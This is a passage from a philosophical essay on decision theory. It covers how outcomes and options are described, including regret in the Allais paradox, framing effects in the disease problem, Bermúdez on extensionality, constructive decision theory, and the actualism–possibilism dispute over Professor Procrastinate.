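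Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, gives a Humean reply that rejects Broome's restriction altogether. Suppose someone irrationally prefers x to y, always chooses x and will pay extra for it. Under Broome's restriction, x and y are the same outcome, so she violates expected utility theory whenever she pays. Schwarz thinks this misplaces the fault, because her desire is irrational but she is doing exactly what serves it. He accepts that any behaviour fits some set of desires, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

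This amounts to rejecting step 4. Transitivity doesn't limit choices considered on their own, but it does limit the choices of a person who cares about some things and not others. If Maurice really doesn't mind what people think of him, his circular preferences are a mistake. The reply seems right to me as far as consistency goes, but it leaves the theory with no grounds for criticising someone whose desires are consistent and terrible.

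The two limits differ on considerations nobody has noticed. The people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant had no view about carbon emissions. Their description of the outcomes passes Dreier's test because it left out nothing they cared about, but it fails Broome's because a difference in emissions would have justified a preference, whether or not they could have known that.

### Adding regret to the Allais gambles

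Redescription is best known for defending expected utility against the common preference for A over B and C over D in the Allais gambles. An urn with 100 numbered balls can produce all four gambles.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | Nothing, *with regret* | $1 million |
| C | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |
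| D | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |

Without the words in italics, A and B have the same outcome in the last column, and so do C and D. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom behind his businessman example, the agent should ignore a column in which her two options have the same outcome. Once she ignores the last column, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between D and C, so preferring both A and C violates the principle.

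With the words added, the two choices are no longer alike. Someone who took B and drew ball 11 gave up a certain million, while someone who took C would probably have won nothing anyway. Broome's limit allows the added words, because regret is unpleasant and it is reasonable to prefer losing without it.

With Buchak's utilities of 0, 1 and 2, B has an expected utility of 1.09 minus a hundredth of the disutility of the regret. A is therefore better only if that disutility is more than 9, or nine times the utility of the first million. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, any disutility above 1 is enough to make A better, and C is still better than D, by 0.12 to 0.11.

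Baccelli and Mongin object that the table includes regret in only one place. Someone who took A and drew ball 5 has missed out on $5 million and may regret that too. A full theory of regret compares what the agent gets from each ball with what the other gamble would have paid. They find that B and C no longer differ under such a theory, because on ball 11 each pays nothing where the alternative pays $1 million. An agent who avoids regret in this way and prefers A to B will also prefer D to C. One theory of regret produces the usual pair of choices, but only by assuming that the two gambles use separate draws.

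The person who consoles herself that C would probably have paid nothing is feeling disappointment, because she is comparing what C pays on ball 11 with what it pays on the other balls, not with what the other gamble pays. Suppose, in a crude version of a theory by David Bell, that disappointment reduces the value of any payout below a gamble's average by 0.5. B pays $1.39 million on average, so even its $1 million prize is disappointing, and B is worth 0.64, against 1 for A. C is worth −0.25 and D −0.335. This gives the usual preferences for A over B and C over D.

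Baccelli and Mongin answer that disappointment theory violates the sure-thing principle, since the value of a prize now depends on what the other balls would have paid. They conclude that a properly developed theory can keep the principle or explain the choices, but not both. A defender can reply that Baccelli and Mongin are applying the principle to sums of money. If disappointment is part of the outcome, A and B have different outcomes on balls 12–100, so the principle doesn't require anyone to ignore that column, and the values above are ordinary expected utilities. This saves the principle, but only by making it irrelevant to the choice between A and B. Baccelli and Mongin think a successful defence would go further and show that the principle, together with one of the two preferences, *requires* the other.

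### Only money, or everything the agent cares about

*Localism in decision theory*, another post on Schwarz's blog, defines localism as the view that the description of an outcome may include only a restricted list of features, such as money or well-being. The description must leave out the option that led to the outcome, the alternatives and what would have happened in another state. Economists and psychologists mostly describe outcomes this way. Many philosophers instead include everything the agent cares about, and some treat an outcome as a whole possible world.

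Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the theory. Schwarz suggests that economists want to predict how people will buy and sell, and a utility function over goods is useful for that even if it is slightly wrong about everyone. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goals. But this difference in purpose doesn't settle the dispute with Buchak, because she defends localism as part of a theory of *rational* choice. She objects that unrestricted outcomes make every pattern of choice permissible and prevent us from inferring beliefs and desires from choices.

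*Localism in decision theory* replies that the unrestricted theory still determines what an agent with given beliefs and desires should choose. Even if some desires are too strange to allow, localism is an odd way to exclude them, because it permits a basic desire to own either exactly 48,526 concert tickets or a number of dollars divisible by 217, but rules out a basic desire for fairness or integrity.

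Faria has a more specific objection to putting everything into outcomes, which is that certainty is not a feature of any one outcome in gamble A. The million on ball 5 is certain only because the other 99 balls also pay a million. Writing "certain" into each cell presents a fact about the whole row as a fact about each cell. A model with a separate measure of how much the agent values certainty would show why she chooses as she does, and would be more useful for advising her about the next gamble.

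Broome answers that what happens in other states can affect how the agent feels in this one, and the feeling is part of this outcome. This works for regret and anxiety, but less obviously for fairness. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, we can give a benefit to Ann outright or toss a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets it. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the benefit either way, but only the toss gave Bob a chance, and this matters whether or not he feels anything about it. Broome suggested that a feature of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise, just as a ship that never burns can still be inflammable. According to Faria, Broome later decided that this kind of fairness should not be included in the outcomes.

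Buchak's point about working out desires from choices is stronger. *Objects of revealed preference*, also on Schwarz's blog, describes someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana. She may prefer apples, but she may also have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, or like whatever is on the left, or like apples on Monday afternoons in Paris. If the description has to allow for all of these, no option appears in two different choices, and her choices reveal nothing general about her. Schwarz admits he has no good solution. An agent deciding for herself can manage without one, since she has some idea of why she wants the apple, but an observer or adviser has to start with a short list of things she might care about and may leave out the one that matters.

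### Gambles that nobody could offer

Rich outcomes also cause a problem for Savage's theorem. To derive utilities, Savage has to assume that the agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states. These assignments include a "constant act" for each outcome, which produces that outcome in every state.

Constant acts are strange even with ordinary outcomes. Gaifman and Liu, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, note that the cook would have to rank an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. A traveller deciding between the plane and the train would have to consider arriving by plane when the flight is cancelled. She can imagine such a miracle, but she also has to take it seriously enough to rank it alongside her real options.

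The demand is even harder to make sense of when outcomes mention the agent's feelings or the other options. If an outcome is "$1 million, after an anxious wait to find out", its constant act pays $1 million whatever happens, so the agent has nothing to be anxious about. If outcomes mention fairness, the agent would have to rank an act that gives Bob a fair chance but whose outcome is that he never had one.

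She must also rank gamble B with the regret removed. If she prefers C to D, the sure-thing principle lets us change "nothing" to "$1 million" on balls 12–100 in both gambles without reversing her preference. D then becomes A, and C becomes B without regret, so she must prefer regret-free B to A. The principle does constrain her preferences after all, but the constraint involves a gamble that nobody could offer her.

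Broome accepts that his approach threatens Savage's assumption but doesn't think the threat is serious. The assumption is part of one proof, and someone could maximise expected utility even if it were false. He also expects that the theorem could be proved without it, though Faria notes that he doesn't show this.

Gaifman and Liu have since proved part of this. Instead of a constant act for every outcome, they require only two constant acts that the agent does not rank equally, so the traveller no longer has to imagine landing on a cancelled flight. This is enough to assign a utility to every outcome that some available act has a nonzero probability of producing, and to show that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. The result covers only acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which they think are all that a realistic decision theory needs.

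Gaifman and Liu's result helps less with regret. Like Savage, they assume that an agent can cut and paste acts, following one act in some states and another in the rest. If we combine C's outcomes on balls 1–11 with A's on balls 12–100, the new act pays $5 million, nothing without regret, or $1 million, which is again B without the regret. The weaker requirement removes outcomes that are impossible in a given *state*, but it still allows combinations that are impossible because an outcome depends on the rest of the act. Jeffrey's theory avoids constant acts differently, by attaching utilities to propositions, but Gaifman and Liu think it has serious problems of its own.

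### Considerations as properties

So far the features of an outcome have been words added to a cell. Franz Dietrich and Christian List give them a formal role. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive an agent's preferences from the reasons that motivate her and a "weighing relation" that ranks combinations of those reasons. The version in Dietrich and List (2016), *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, has two parts:

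- a *motivational salience function*, M, which takes a choice situation K and returns M(K), the set of properties the agent cares about there;
- a *fundamental preference relation*, which ranks bundles of properties.

In situation K, the agent sees each option as the bundle of properties in M(K) that the option has, and chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. A shopper who cares about fat and flavour sees a yoghurt as {low-fat, fruit-flavoured} and ignores the number of letters on the label. A property can belong to the option itself (being low-fat), relate the option to the alternatives (being the cheapest on the shelf), or belong to the situation alone (whether music is playing).

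For the polite guest, the relevant properties are the kind of fruit and the relational property of being the larger of two apples. His fundamental ranking is {big apple}, {orange}, {small apple}, {big apple, larger of two}. His ranking and the properties he cares about stay the same at every meal, and only the bundles on offer change. By contrast, when a shopper thinks about her diet in one supermarket but not in another, the set of properties she cares about, M(K), changes. Dietrich and List suggest that many cases of bounded rationality are like the shopper's and many sophisticated choices are like the guest's, though they don't claim the division is exact.

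The model lets us say what it means for a consideration to be missing. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, use it to explain how preferences change when new properties become salient. If the shopper reads that one of the yoghurts contains an artificial sweetener, she may reverse her choice even though her ranking of bundles has not changed. Unlike a plain ranking of yoghurts, the model also makes predictions about unfamiliar options, since a new yoghurt may combine properties that she has already weighed elsewhere.

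But what puts a property into M(K)? Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who chooses coffee over peppermint tea for the taste, when the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which she cares only about the colour of the cup predicts the same choice. Defining the salient properties as the ones that are her reasons would make the model assume the notion of a reason instead of explaining it. Seeing what she chooses when offered other options, such as tea in a red cup, would help, but an observer can only test for properties he has thought of.

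Schwarz also points out that many things we call reasons are not properties the agent values. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but most people who carry one don't want it to rain. They want to stay dry, and when it rains, staying dry depends on having the umbrella. In a decision table, dryness belongs in the outcomes and rain in the states. The Icelandic builders lacked a reason like the rain, since they may well have cared about droughts and floods already.

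## Equivalent descriptions that lead to different choices

### The disease problem

The example of the polite guest needed two descriptions of the big apple because the guest cares whether taking it is rude. Other pairs of descriptions differ only in their wording, and people still choose differently depending on which one they are given.

In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. Each student chose between two programmes for responding to it. One group read the programmes' outcomes as numbers of lives saved, and another read them as numbers of deaths.

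| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved": 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die": 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both rows describe the same two programmes. No student saw both rows, so the results don't show that any particular student chose inconsistently. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other.

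Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters less the further the outcome is from that point. Saving 600 people then seems less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the sure programme. Similarly, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, which favours the gamble.

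Later studies have confirmed the effect, though usually at about half the size. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, cites an analysis of more than 40 studies in which 63 per cent of people chose the sure option when it was worded as a gain and 41 per cent when it was worded as a loss. A meta-analysis that corrected for unpublished results put the difference at 0.52 standard deviations. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, tested a version of the problem on 102,830 people in 49 countries, and their data give a difference of 0.61 on a similar scale.

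In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, the psychologist Michael DeKay (2026) tested many variants on 1,697 American adults. People chose the gamble 23.8 per cent of the time with the standard gain wording and 47.5 per cent of the time with the standard loss wording, just short of a majority.

### Paying for a change of wording

These choices appear to break a requirement called invariance, or extensionality. Tversky and Kahneman say in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that if a person would see on reflection that two descriptions are of the same problem, they should lead her to the same choice even if she doesn't reflect. Partition invariance, by contrast, is a property of a decision rule, and a rule can have it even if the people who use it don't choose consistently.

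Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists have dropped the lowest-ranked one, the principle that the common Allais preferences violate. The hardest to give up is invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice, yet people violate it too. Tversky and Kahneman therefore conclude that no single theory can both describe how people choose and tell them how they ought to choose.

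The standard argument for the requirement is a version of the "money pump", which Tversky and Kahneman mention in connection with circular preferences. Suppose a health official has the gamble in place. An adviser describes the options in terms of lives saved, and she pays a small fee to switch to the sure programme. The adviser then describes the same options in terms of deaths, and she pays another fee to switch back, so she has paid twice to end up with the programme she started with.

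People can also lose money this way when no one is trying to exploit them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at the same time. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three per cent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all chose the better pair.

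The money pump works best on someone who doesn't notice that the adviser is offering her old programme back. If she notices, she can refuse the second trade, but she then has to act against one of her two preferences. So the argument is a reason for her to settle on one ranking, but it doesn't establish which one.

### What a listener can infer from the words

A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent descriptions may reveal something to the listener. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions *information equivalent* if the listener can infer nothing relevant to her own choice from which one the speaker used. They argue that a framing effect can't be called irrational unless the descriptions are information equivalent as well as logically equivalent.

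Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in which the shoppers are being sensible. Calling the beef 75 per cent lean suggests that most ground beef is less lean, while calling it 25 per cent fat suggests that most is less fatty. A shopper who doesn't know how lean ground beef usually is learns something about this from the label, much as Sen's guest learned something about the house from the offer of cocaine. Her probabilities differ depending on the label, so her choices can differ too.

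Listeners also seem to know when to stop making these inferences. In an experiment by Leong (2018), once speakers and listeners were competing, the speakers no longer chose their words according to what was normal, and the listeners no longer inferred anything from the choice of words.

This defence fits the beef example better than the disease example. The official uses "saved" to describe both programmes, so for the defence to work, the word would somehow have to count in favour of the sure programme over the gamble.

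The two wordings can lead to different choices if a reader takes them to describe different outcomes. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so she may take it to mean "at least 200". Suppose she therefore expects about 250 survivors, but takes "400 people will die" to mean about 450 deaths. The sure programme then saves 250 people in the first wording and only 150 in the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. Even if she cares only about the average number of survivors, she should choose the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

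DeKay tested this by stating both halves of every option, as in "200 people are saved and 400 people are not saved". People then chose the gamble 25.0 per cent of the time in the gain wording and 34.9 per cent in the loss wording. The gap between the wordings fell from 23.7 points to 9.9, so more than half of the standard effect comes from what the descriptions leave out. Earlier studies had mostly found no effect with complete descriptions, but they were small.

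It is less clear that people read "at least" into incomplete descriptions. In earlier work, they were less likely to do so for the gamble than for the sure option, yet incomplete descriptions of the gamble affected choices nearly twice as much. DeKay prefers the explanation that an option is attractive when only its good half is mentioned and unattractive when only its bad half is, and that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved".

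Whatever the mechanism, leaving out part of a description can greatly change what people choose. Scaled to 600 lives, one of DeKay's versions offered a choice between "200 people are saved" and "2/3 chance that no people are saved", and people took the gamble 11.3 per cent of the time. Another offered "400 people die" or "1/3 chance that no people die", and they took the gamble 82.3 per cent of the time. All four phrases are true, and both versions describe the same two programmes.

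### Oedipus and his mother

Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and would be horrified to marry his mother. Jocasta is his mother, so he ranks the same marriage differently under two descriptions. He hasn't reasoned badly, because reflection couldn't tell him who she is. He would still break a rule that required people to rank a thing the same way under every true description. Tversky and Kahneman's version covers only descriptions that he would recognise as equivalent, so he doesn't break it.

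Anna Mahtani argues in *The objects of credence* that credences, or degrees of belief, generally depend on how we describe the things they are about. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus can be more confident that Hesperus is bright than that Phosphorus is bright. Mahtani concludes that our credences are about objects "under designators", meaning objects as we name or describe them, and that this matters for decision theory.

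If Mahtani is right, how likely an agent thinks a state is depends on how the state is described. The agent's decision table may also need a column for Hesperus being bright and Phosphorus not, which an astronomer would delete as impossible because both names refer to Venus. Oedipus could have included a column for "Jocasta is my mother" only if the possibility had occurred to him.

### Knowing both descriptions

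The students in the disease experiment presumably didn't realise there was a second description, and Oedipus had no way of knowing the one in his case. It is harder to defend someone who knows that two descriptions fit the same thing and still ranks it differently under each. Bermúdez (2022), in *Against extensionality*, argues that this can be rational.

One of his examples is Agamemnon, whose fleet is stuck at Aulis without wind on its way to Troy. A prophet blames the goddess Artemis, and the only remedy is for Agamemnon to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

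- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls his preferences "quasi-cyclical" because they would form a cycle if the two descriptions counted as one option. The argument for calling them rational is roughly as follows.

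1. People never choose between bare outcomes, only between outcomes as they conceive of them.
2. The reasons an agent can see depend on how she conceives of an outcome, and one description may almost hide the reasons that another brings out.
3. When a decision is complicated, a rational agent should be sensitive to all the reasons, so she should look at it under more than one description.
4. This can leave her with a different preference under each description.
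5. Since she got these preferences by responding to reasons as she should, they are rational.

Bermúdez doesn't extend this defence to every framing effect. In the classic experiments, people typically back down when someone points out the inconsistency, which suggests that they themselves regard it as a mistake.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over *aspects* of outcomes. In Dietrich and List's terms, the sacrifice is a single bundle of properties, {obeys Artemis, kills his daughter}. Agamemnon has to rank the whole bundle against failing the fleet, but each of his supposed preferences compares only part of it. On this view, he has two preferences "other things being equal". He would rather obey the goddess than fail the fleet if obeying her didn't require killing his daughter, and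 he would rather fail the fleet than kill his daughter if no goddess were involved. These preferences are compatible, just as someone can like a flat's location and dislike its rent.

Both replies target step 4. Looking at the sacrifice under each description gives Agamemnon reasons for and against it, but the critics seem right that he still has to weigh them, because he must either sacrifice Iphigenia or not, and his quasi-cyclical preferences don't determine which. Bermúdez could answer that some decisions are too complicated for any wider description to combine the reasons. But then Agamemnon can't rank the sacrifice against failing the fleet, so he violates completeness rather than invariance.

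Kühberger makes the narrower point that different descriptions of the killing draw attention to different reasons, but it is much harder to see what reason someone could have for liking a project with a 70 per cent chance of success and disliking one with a 30 per cent chance of failure. Broome's test from the last section gives the same result, because a change of wording alone doesn't justify a preference.

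Bermúdez's self-control example is better, because redescribing an outcome does settle the choice. Someone would rather have another drink than a clear head in the morning, but would rather have resisted temptation than have the drink. If she keeps the second description in mind, she can turn the drink down and still do what she most prefers. There is some evidence that thinking about rewards differently helps. In a 1975 experiment that Bermúdez cites, children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Those who thought of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those who thought about the taste.

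The drinker's two descriptions are not equivalent, though. Bermúdez suggests that she may value having resisted because it is virtuous, or because it shows that she can resist again, and "a clear head in the morning" leaves out both reasons. A table that listed everything she cares about would have one entry, with one utility, for the outcome of resisting. Reframing is useful as part of her decision procedure because it reminds her of reasons she would otherwise overlook at the bar, and she can use it without giving up invariance as a criterion.

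### Options as programs

Savage starts with states and outcomes and builds options out of them. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, go the other way and start with the words in which the agent considers her options. They point out that real choices don't come with a list of states. People choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "leave the money in the bank". The construction goes like this:

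1. The agent has a finite list of *tests*, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the economy will be strong next year". She can combine them with "and" and "not". She also has a finite list of basic choices.
2. Her options are simple programs. A program is either a basic choice or an instruction of the form "if *t* then *a* else *b*", where *t* is a test and *a* and *b* are programs.
3. She ranks the programs, and her ranking may have gaps.
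4. She has a *theory*, which is the set of tests she takes for granted as true.
5. With n basic tests there are 2ⁿ ways to answer all of them. Her theory rules some of these out. For each combination of answers that remains, every program leads to some basic choice.
6. Her ranking must satisfy a *cancellation* axiom. Take two equally long lists of programs that lead to the same basic choices, the same number of times, under every remaining combination of answers. She may not rank every program in the first list at least as high as its partner in the second, and one of them strictly higher.

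Cancellation implies several of the usual axioms. For example, applying it to the lists (a, b, c) and (b, c, a) gives transitivity. Blume and colleagues use a slightly stronger version for rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked.

They then prove that an agent's ranking satisfies the axiom if and only if someone can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities under which she ranks programs by expected utility. If her ranking has no gaps, one probability function and one utility function are enough, and the remaining combinations of answers can serve as the states. If it has gaps, the construction may need several pairs of functions, and she ranks one program at least as high as another only when its expected utility is at least as high under every pair.

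Blume and colleagues apply this to an experiment on treatments for lung cancer. Some people read that 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation and recovery, and others read that 10 of 100 die, with equivalent figures for later years and for radiation therapy. Eighteen per cent of those given the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those given the mortality figures. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

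To simplify, let L be the test "90 of 100 surgery patients live" and D the test "10 of 100 surgery patients die". A patient prefers surgery to radiation in programs that begin "if L", and radiation to surgery in programs that begin "if D". If her theory doesn't connect L with D, she has four states, one for each combination of L and D being true or false, and the invented numbers below represent her preferences.

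| State | Probability | Utility of surgery minus utility of radiation |
|---|---|---|
| L and D both true | 0.25 | 0 |
| L true, D false | 0.25 | +2 |
| L false, D true | 0.25 | −2 |
| Both false | 0.25 | 0 |

If L is true, she is in the first or second state, and she maximises expected utility by choosing surgery, which is better by 1 on average. If D is true, she is in the first or third state, and she maximises expected utility by choosing radiation, which is better by 1 on average.

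If her theory also includes "L if and only if D", the two middle states disappear, leaving one state where L and D are both true and one where neither is. Surgery can't be both better and worse than radiation in the state where both are true, so no choice of numbers will represent her preferences. In general, the axiom requires an agent to be indifferent between programs that are equivalent under her own theory. It therefore keeps a form of invariance, but one that depends on the agent's theory.

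Blume and colleagues also extend the result to people who miss purely logical equivalences. Few people would see at a glance that "(p and q) or r" is equivalent to "not ((not p and not r) or (not q and not r))", and the theorem can cover someone who bets differently on the two.

This supports expected utility as a description of how people choose. An experimenter who says that the patient violates the theory is testing both whether she maximises expected utility and whether she divides up the possibilities as the experimenter does. The experiment may have refuted only the second. The theory still isn't empty, because it rules out circular rankings of programs.

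The construction doesn't show that the patient is rational, and Blume and colleagues take no stand on this. She gives half her probability to states in which exactly one of L and D is true, which is impossible. The construction therefore puts the fault in her beliefs instead of her choices. It would represent Oedipus in the same way, with a state in which Jocasta is not his mother. But he lacked a fact he couldn't have worked out, while the patient failed to subtract 90 from 100. To criticise her and excuse him, we need a standard for what people ought to notice, and the cancellation axiom doesn't supply one. Maximising doesn't protect her from the money pump either, because she will pay to switch treatments each time someone changes the wording.

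Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability of the states that the observer considers impossible, which is 0.5 here. But her ranking doesn't determine that number. If the two middle states had a probability of 0.05 each and the other two 0.45 each, and the differences in utility were +10 and −10, surgery would still be better by 1 given L and worse by 1 given D, but the measured bias would be 0.1.

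The construction also allows a lot of freedom in defining outcomes. Surgery when only L is true can count as a different outcome from surgery when both are true, so the patient's utilities can vary from state to state. This is close to the trick of labelling each piece of fruit with the pair it came from. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

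None of this helps with Agamemnon's case. If his two descriptions are written as tests, as the survival and mortality figures were, one program begins "if the sacrifice obeys Artemis" and another begins "if the sacrifice kills my daughter". He accepts that both conditions hold, so the two programs are equivalent under his theory if they are otherwise the same, and the axiom requires him to be indifferent between them.

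## How the options themselves are described

### Professor Procrastinate

Two accurate lists of an agent's options can differ in how much detail they include, and this can change which option has the highest expected value.

In the standard example, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He could write an excellent review on time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone less suitable who does the job adequately. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the case in 1986, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Goldman devised the original version in 1978. The values below are invented.

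| Options on the list | Values | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 0; 5 | Decline |
| Accept and write; accept and not write; decline | 10; 0; 5 | Accept and write |

If he maximises expected value over the short list, he should decline, but if he maximises over the long list, he should accept and write, and he can't do both.

Partition invariance doesn't prevent this. If his probability of writing the review after accepting is p, then accepting is worth 10p, which is the correct average of its two versions. Averaging is right for states because the agent can't choose which state occurs. But she can choose among her options, and the best of several options is usually better than their average. Splitting an option can therefore raise the highest value on the list but never lower it. Here both lists favour accepting if p is above 0.5, and they conflict if p is below 0.5.

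### Actualism and possibilism

Philosophers have given two main answers. Actualists hold that the value of an option depends on what would actually happen if the agent took it, including what the agent would do later, so Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists hold that he should do whatever is part of the best course of action he could follow over the rest of his life, so he should accept. Both sides can agree that he is able to write the review and that he won't. In a decision table, an actualist treats Procrastinate's future laziness as part of the state of the world, like the weather, while a possibilist treats his future conduct as part of the option.

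The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst possible outcome. If we change the value of accepting and not writing from 0 to −1,000, possibilism still implies that Procrastinate should accept. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional one to decline if he won't write. But he has to answer the editor today, and if he knows he won't write, he needs to act on the conditional obligation.

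Possibilists can also agree that a friend should tell Procrastinate to decline. Fred Feldman, who defends possibilism, compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right. This explains how good advice can be false, but it helps Procrastinate less when he is advising himself.

Critics usually complain that actualism excuses people too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty just because he is lazy. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, yet an actualist has to say that he should kill the one.

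This complaint is mainly about moral duty, and it has less force when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes someone with a fear of flying who would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. Telling her not to buy one saves her the fare without excusing her from any duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports mixed intuitions about such cases, but for an agent trying to maximise expected utility, actualism seems the better guide.

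Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they accepted both pieces of advice. They thought that what someone ought to do is relative to a set of options, so Procrastinate ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but ought to accept and write if the options are those on the longer list. They argued that he could still do everything he ought to do. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted, so if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

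*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, points out that this defence fails if he is merely very unlikely to write the review. If there is a 10 per cent chance that he will write it, accepting has an expected utility of 1 and declining has 5. Accepting is a bad bet even if he then writes the review. Expected utility is meant for this kind of uncertainty, so a maximiser can't use Jackson and Pargetter's defence.

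### Which alternatives to compare

The dispute grew out of an argument in the 1960s about whether utilitarianism contradicts itself. Suppose a teacher would do the most good by opening the window and shutting the door. Hector-Neri Castañeda assumed that someone who ought to do two things ought to do each of them, and that an act is obligatory only if it does more good than every alternative. It seems to follow that opening the window and shutting the door each do more good than the other.

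Lars Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, because alternatives must exclude one another and the teacher can do both. This resolves the teacher's case, but it can't determine which list Procrastinate should use, since the options on each list already exclude one another.

Comparing an act only with not doing it causes further trouble. Suppose someone can go to work (10), gamble at home (5) or kill someone at home (−1,000), and would commit the murder if he didn't gamble. If the options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", he should gamble, even though he could go to work. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), another post on the same blog, treats the remaining disagreement about such cases as a dispute over what "ought he to gamble?" means, since everyone accepts that gambling is better than what he would otherwise do and that going to work is better still.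 That is fair if everyone can see all three options, but someone who has only the two-item list can't learn from it that he should go to work.

A more systematic proposal is to evaluate only the most specific options. Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, calls this maximalism. A less specific option is then permissible if it is part of a permissible specific one. In Portmore's example, a doctor has a patient who needs an injection. She can inject the right dose, inject the wrong dose or do nothing, and she is forming the intention to kill him with the wrong dose. If her options are just "inject" and "don't inject", she should not inject, because injecting would kill him. But she can choose the dose as she injects, so giving the right dose is still one of her options despite her present intention. Injecting is therefore permissible, because giving the right dose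 is permissible.

Maximalism alone doesn't settle what Procrastinate should do, because "accept and write" may not be one of his options. Goldman proposed that an agent is able, in the relevant sense, to do something later only if she would do it if she now wanted to. If Procrastinate would write the review after firmly resolving to today, "accept and write" is one of his options and he should accept. If he would put it off whatever he resolved today, his most specific options are to accept and not write or to decline, and he should decline. Critics object that this still excuses people for bad habits they can't break by resolving to. But the proposal separates what he can settle today from what he can only predict, and he needs that distinction to choose.

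### When the agent is wrong about what she can do

Agents make mistakes about their abilities. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across but seriously doubts it. Suppose that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 5, and trying and failing −20, and that she thinks she has an even chance of making it. We can compare her with a second hiker who is wrongly certain that she can cross.

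| What counts as an option | Jane can cross but doubts it | The second hiker can't cross but is certain she can |
|---|---|---|
| Actions she can perform | Crossing is listed at 10, so she should cross | Crossing isn't listed, so she should turn back |
| Actions she is certain she can perform | Crossing isn't listed, so she should turn back | Crossing is listed at 10, so she should do the impossible |
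| Decisions she can make now | Deciding to cross is worth −5, so she should turn back | Deciding to cross is worth 10 by her lights, so she should decide to cross |

If Jane's options are the actions she can perform, the expected utility of crossing leaves out the danger of failing, because it averages only over what might happen if she does cross. The advice for the second hiker is sound, but her beliefs would not lead her to it.

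If agents must be certain that they can carry out their options, crossing is not an option for Jane, but it is one for the second hiker. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, notes that Jordan Howard Sobel, the best-known defender of the requirement, stipulated that rational agents are never certain of abilities they lack. Schwarz sees no reason to accept this. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, instead weakens the advice so that an agent ought to do as much of her best option as she can.

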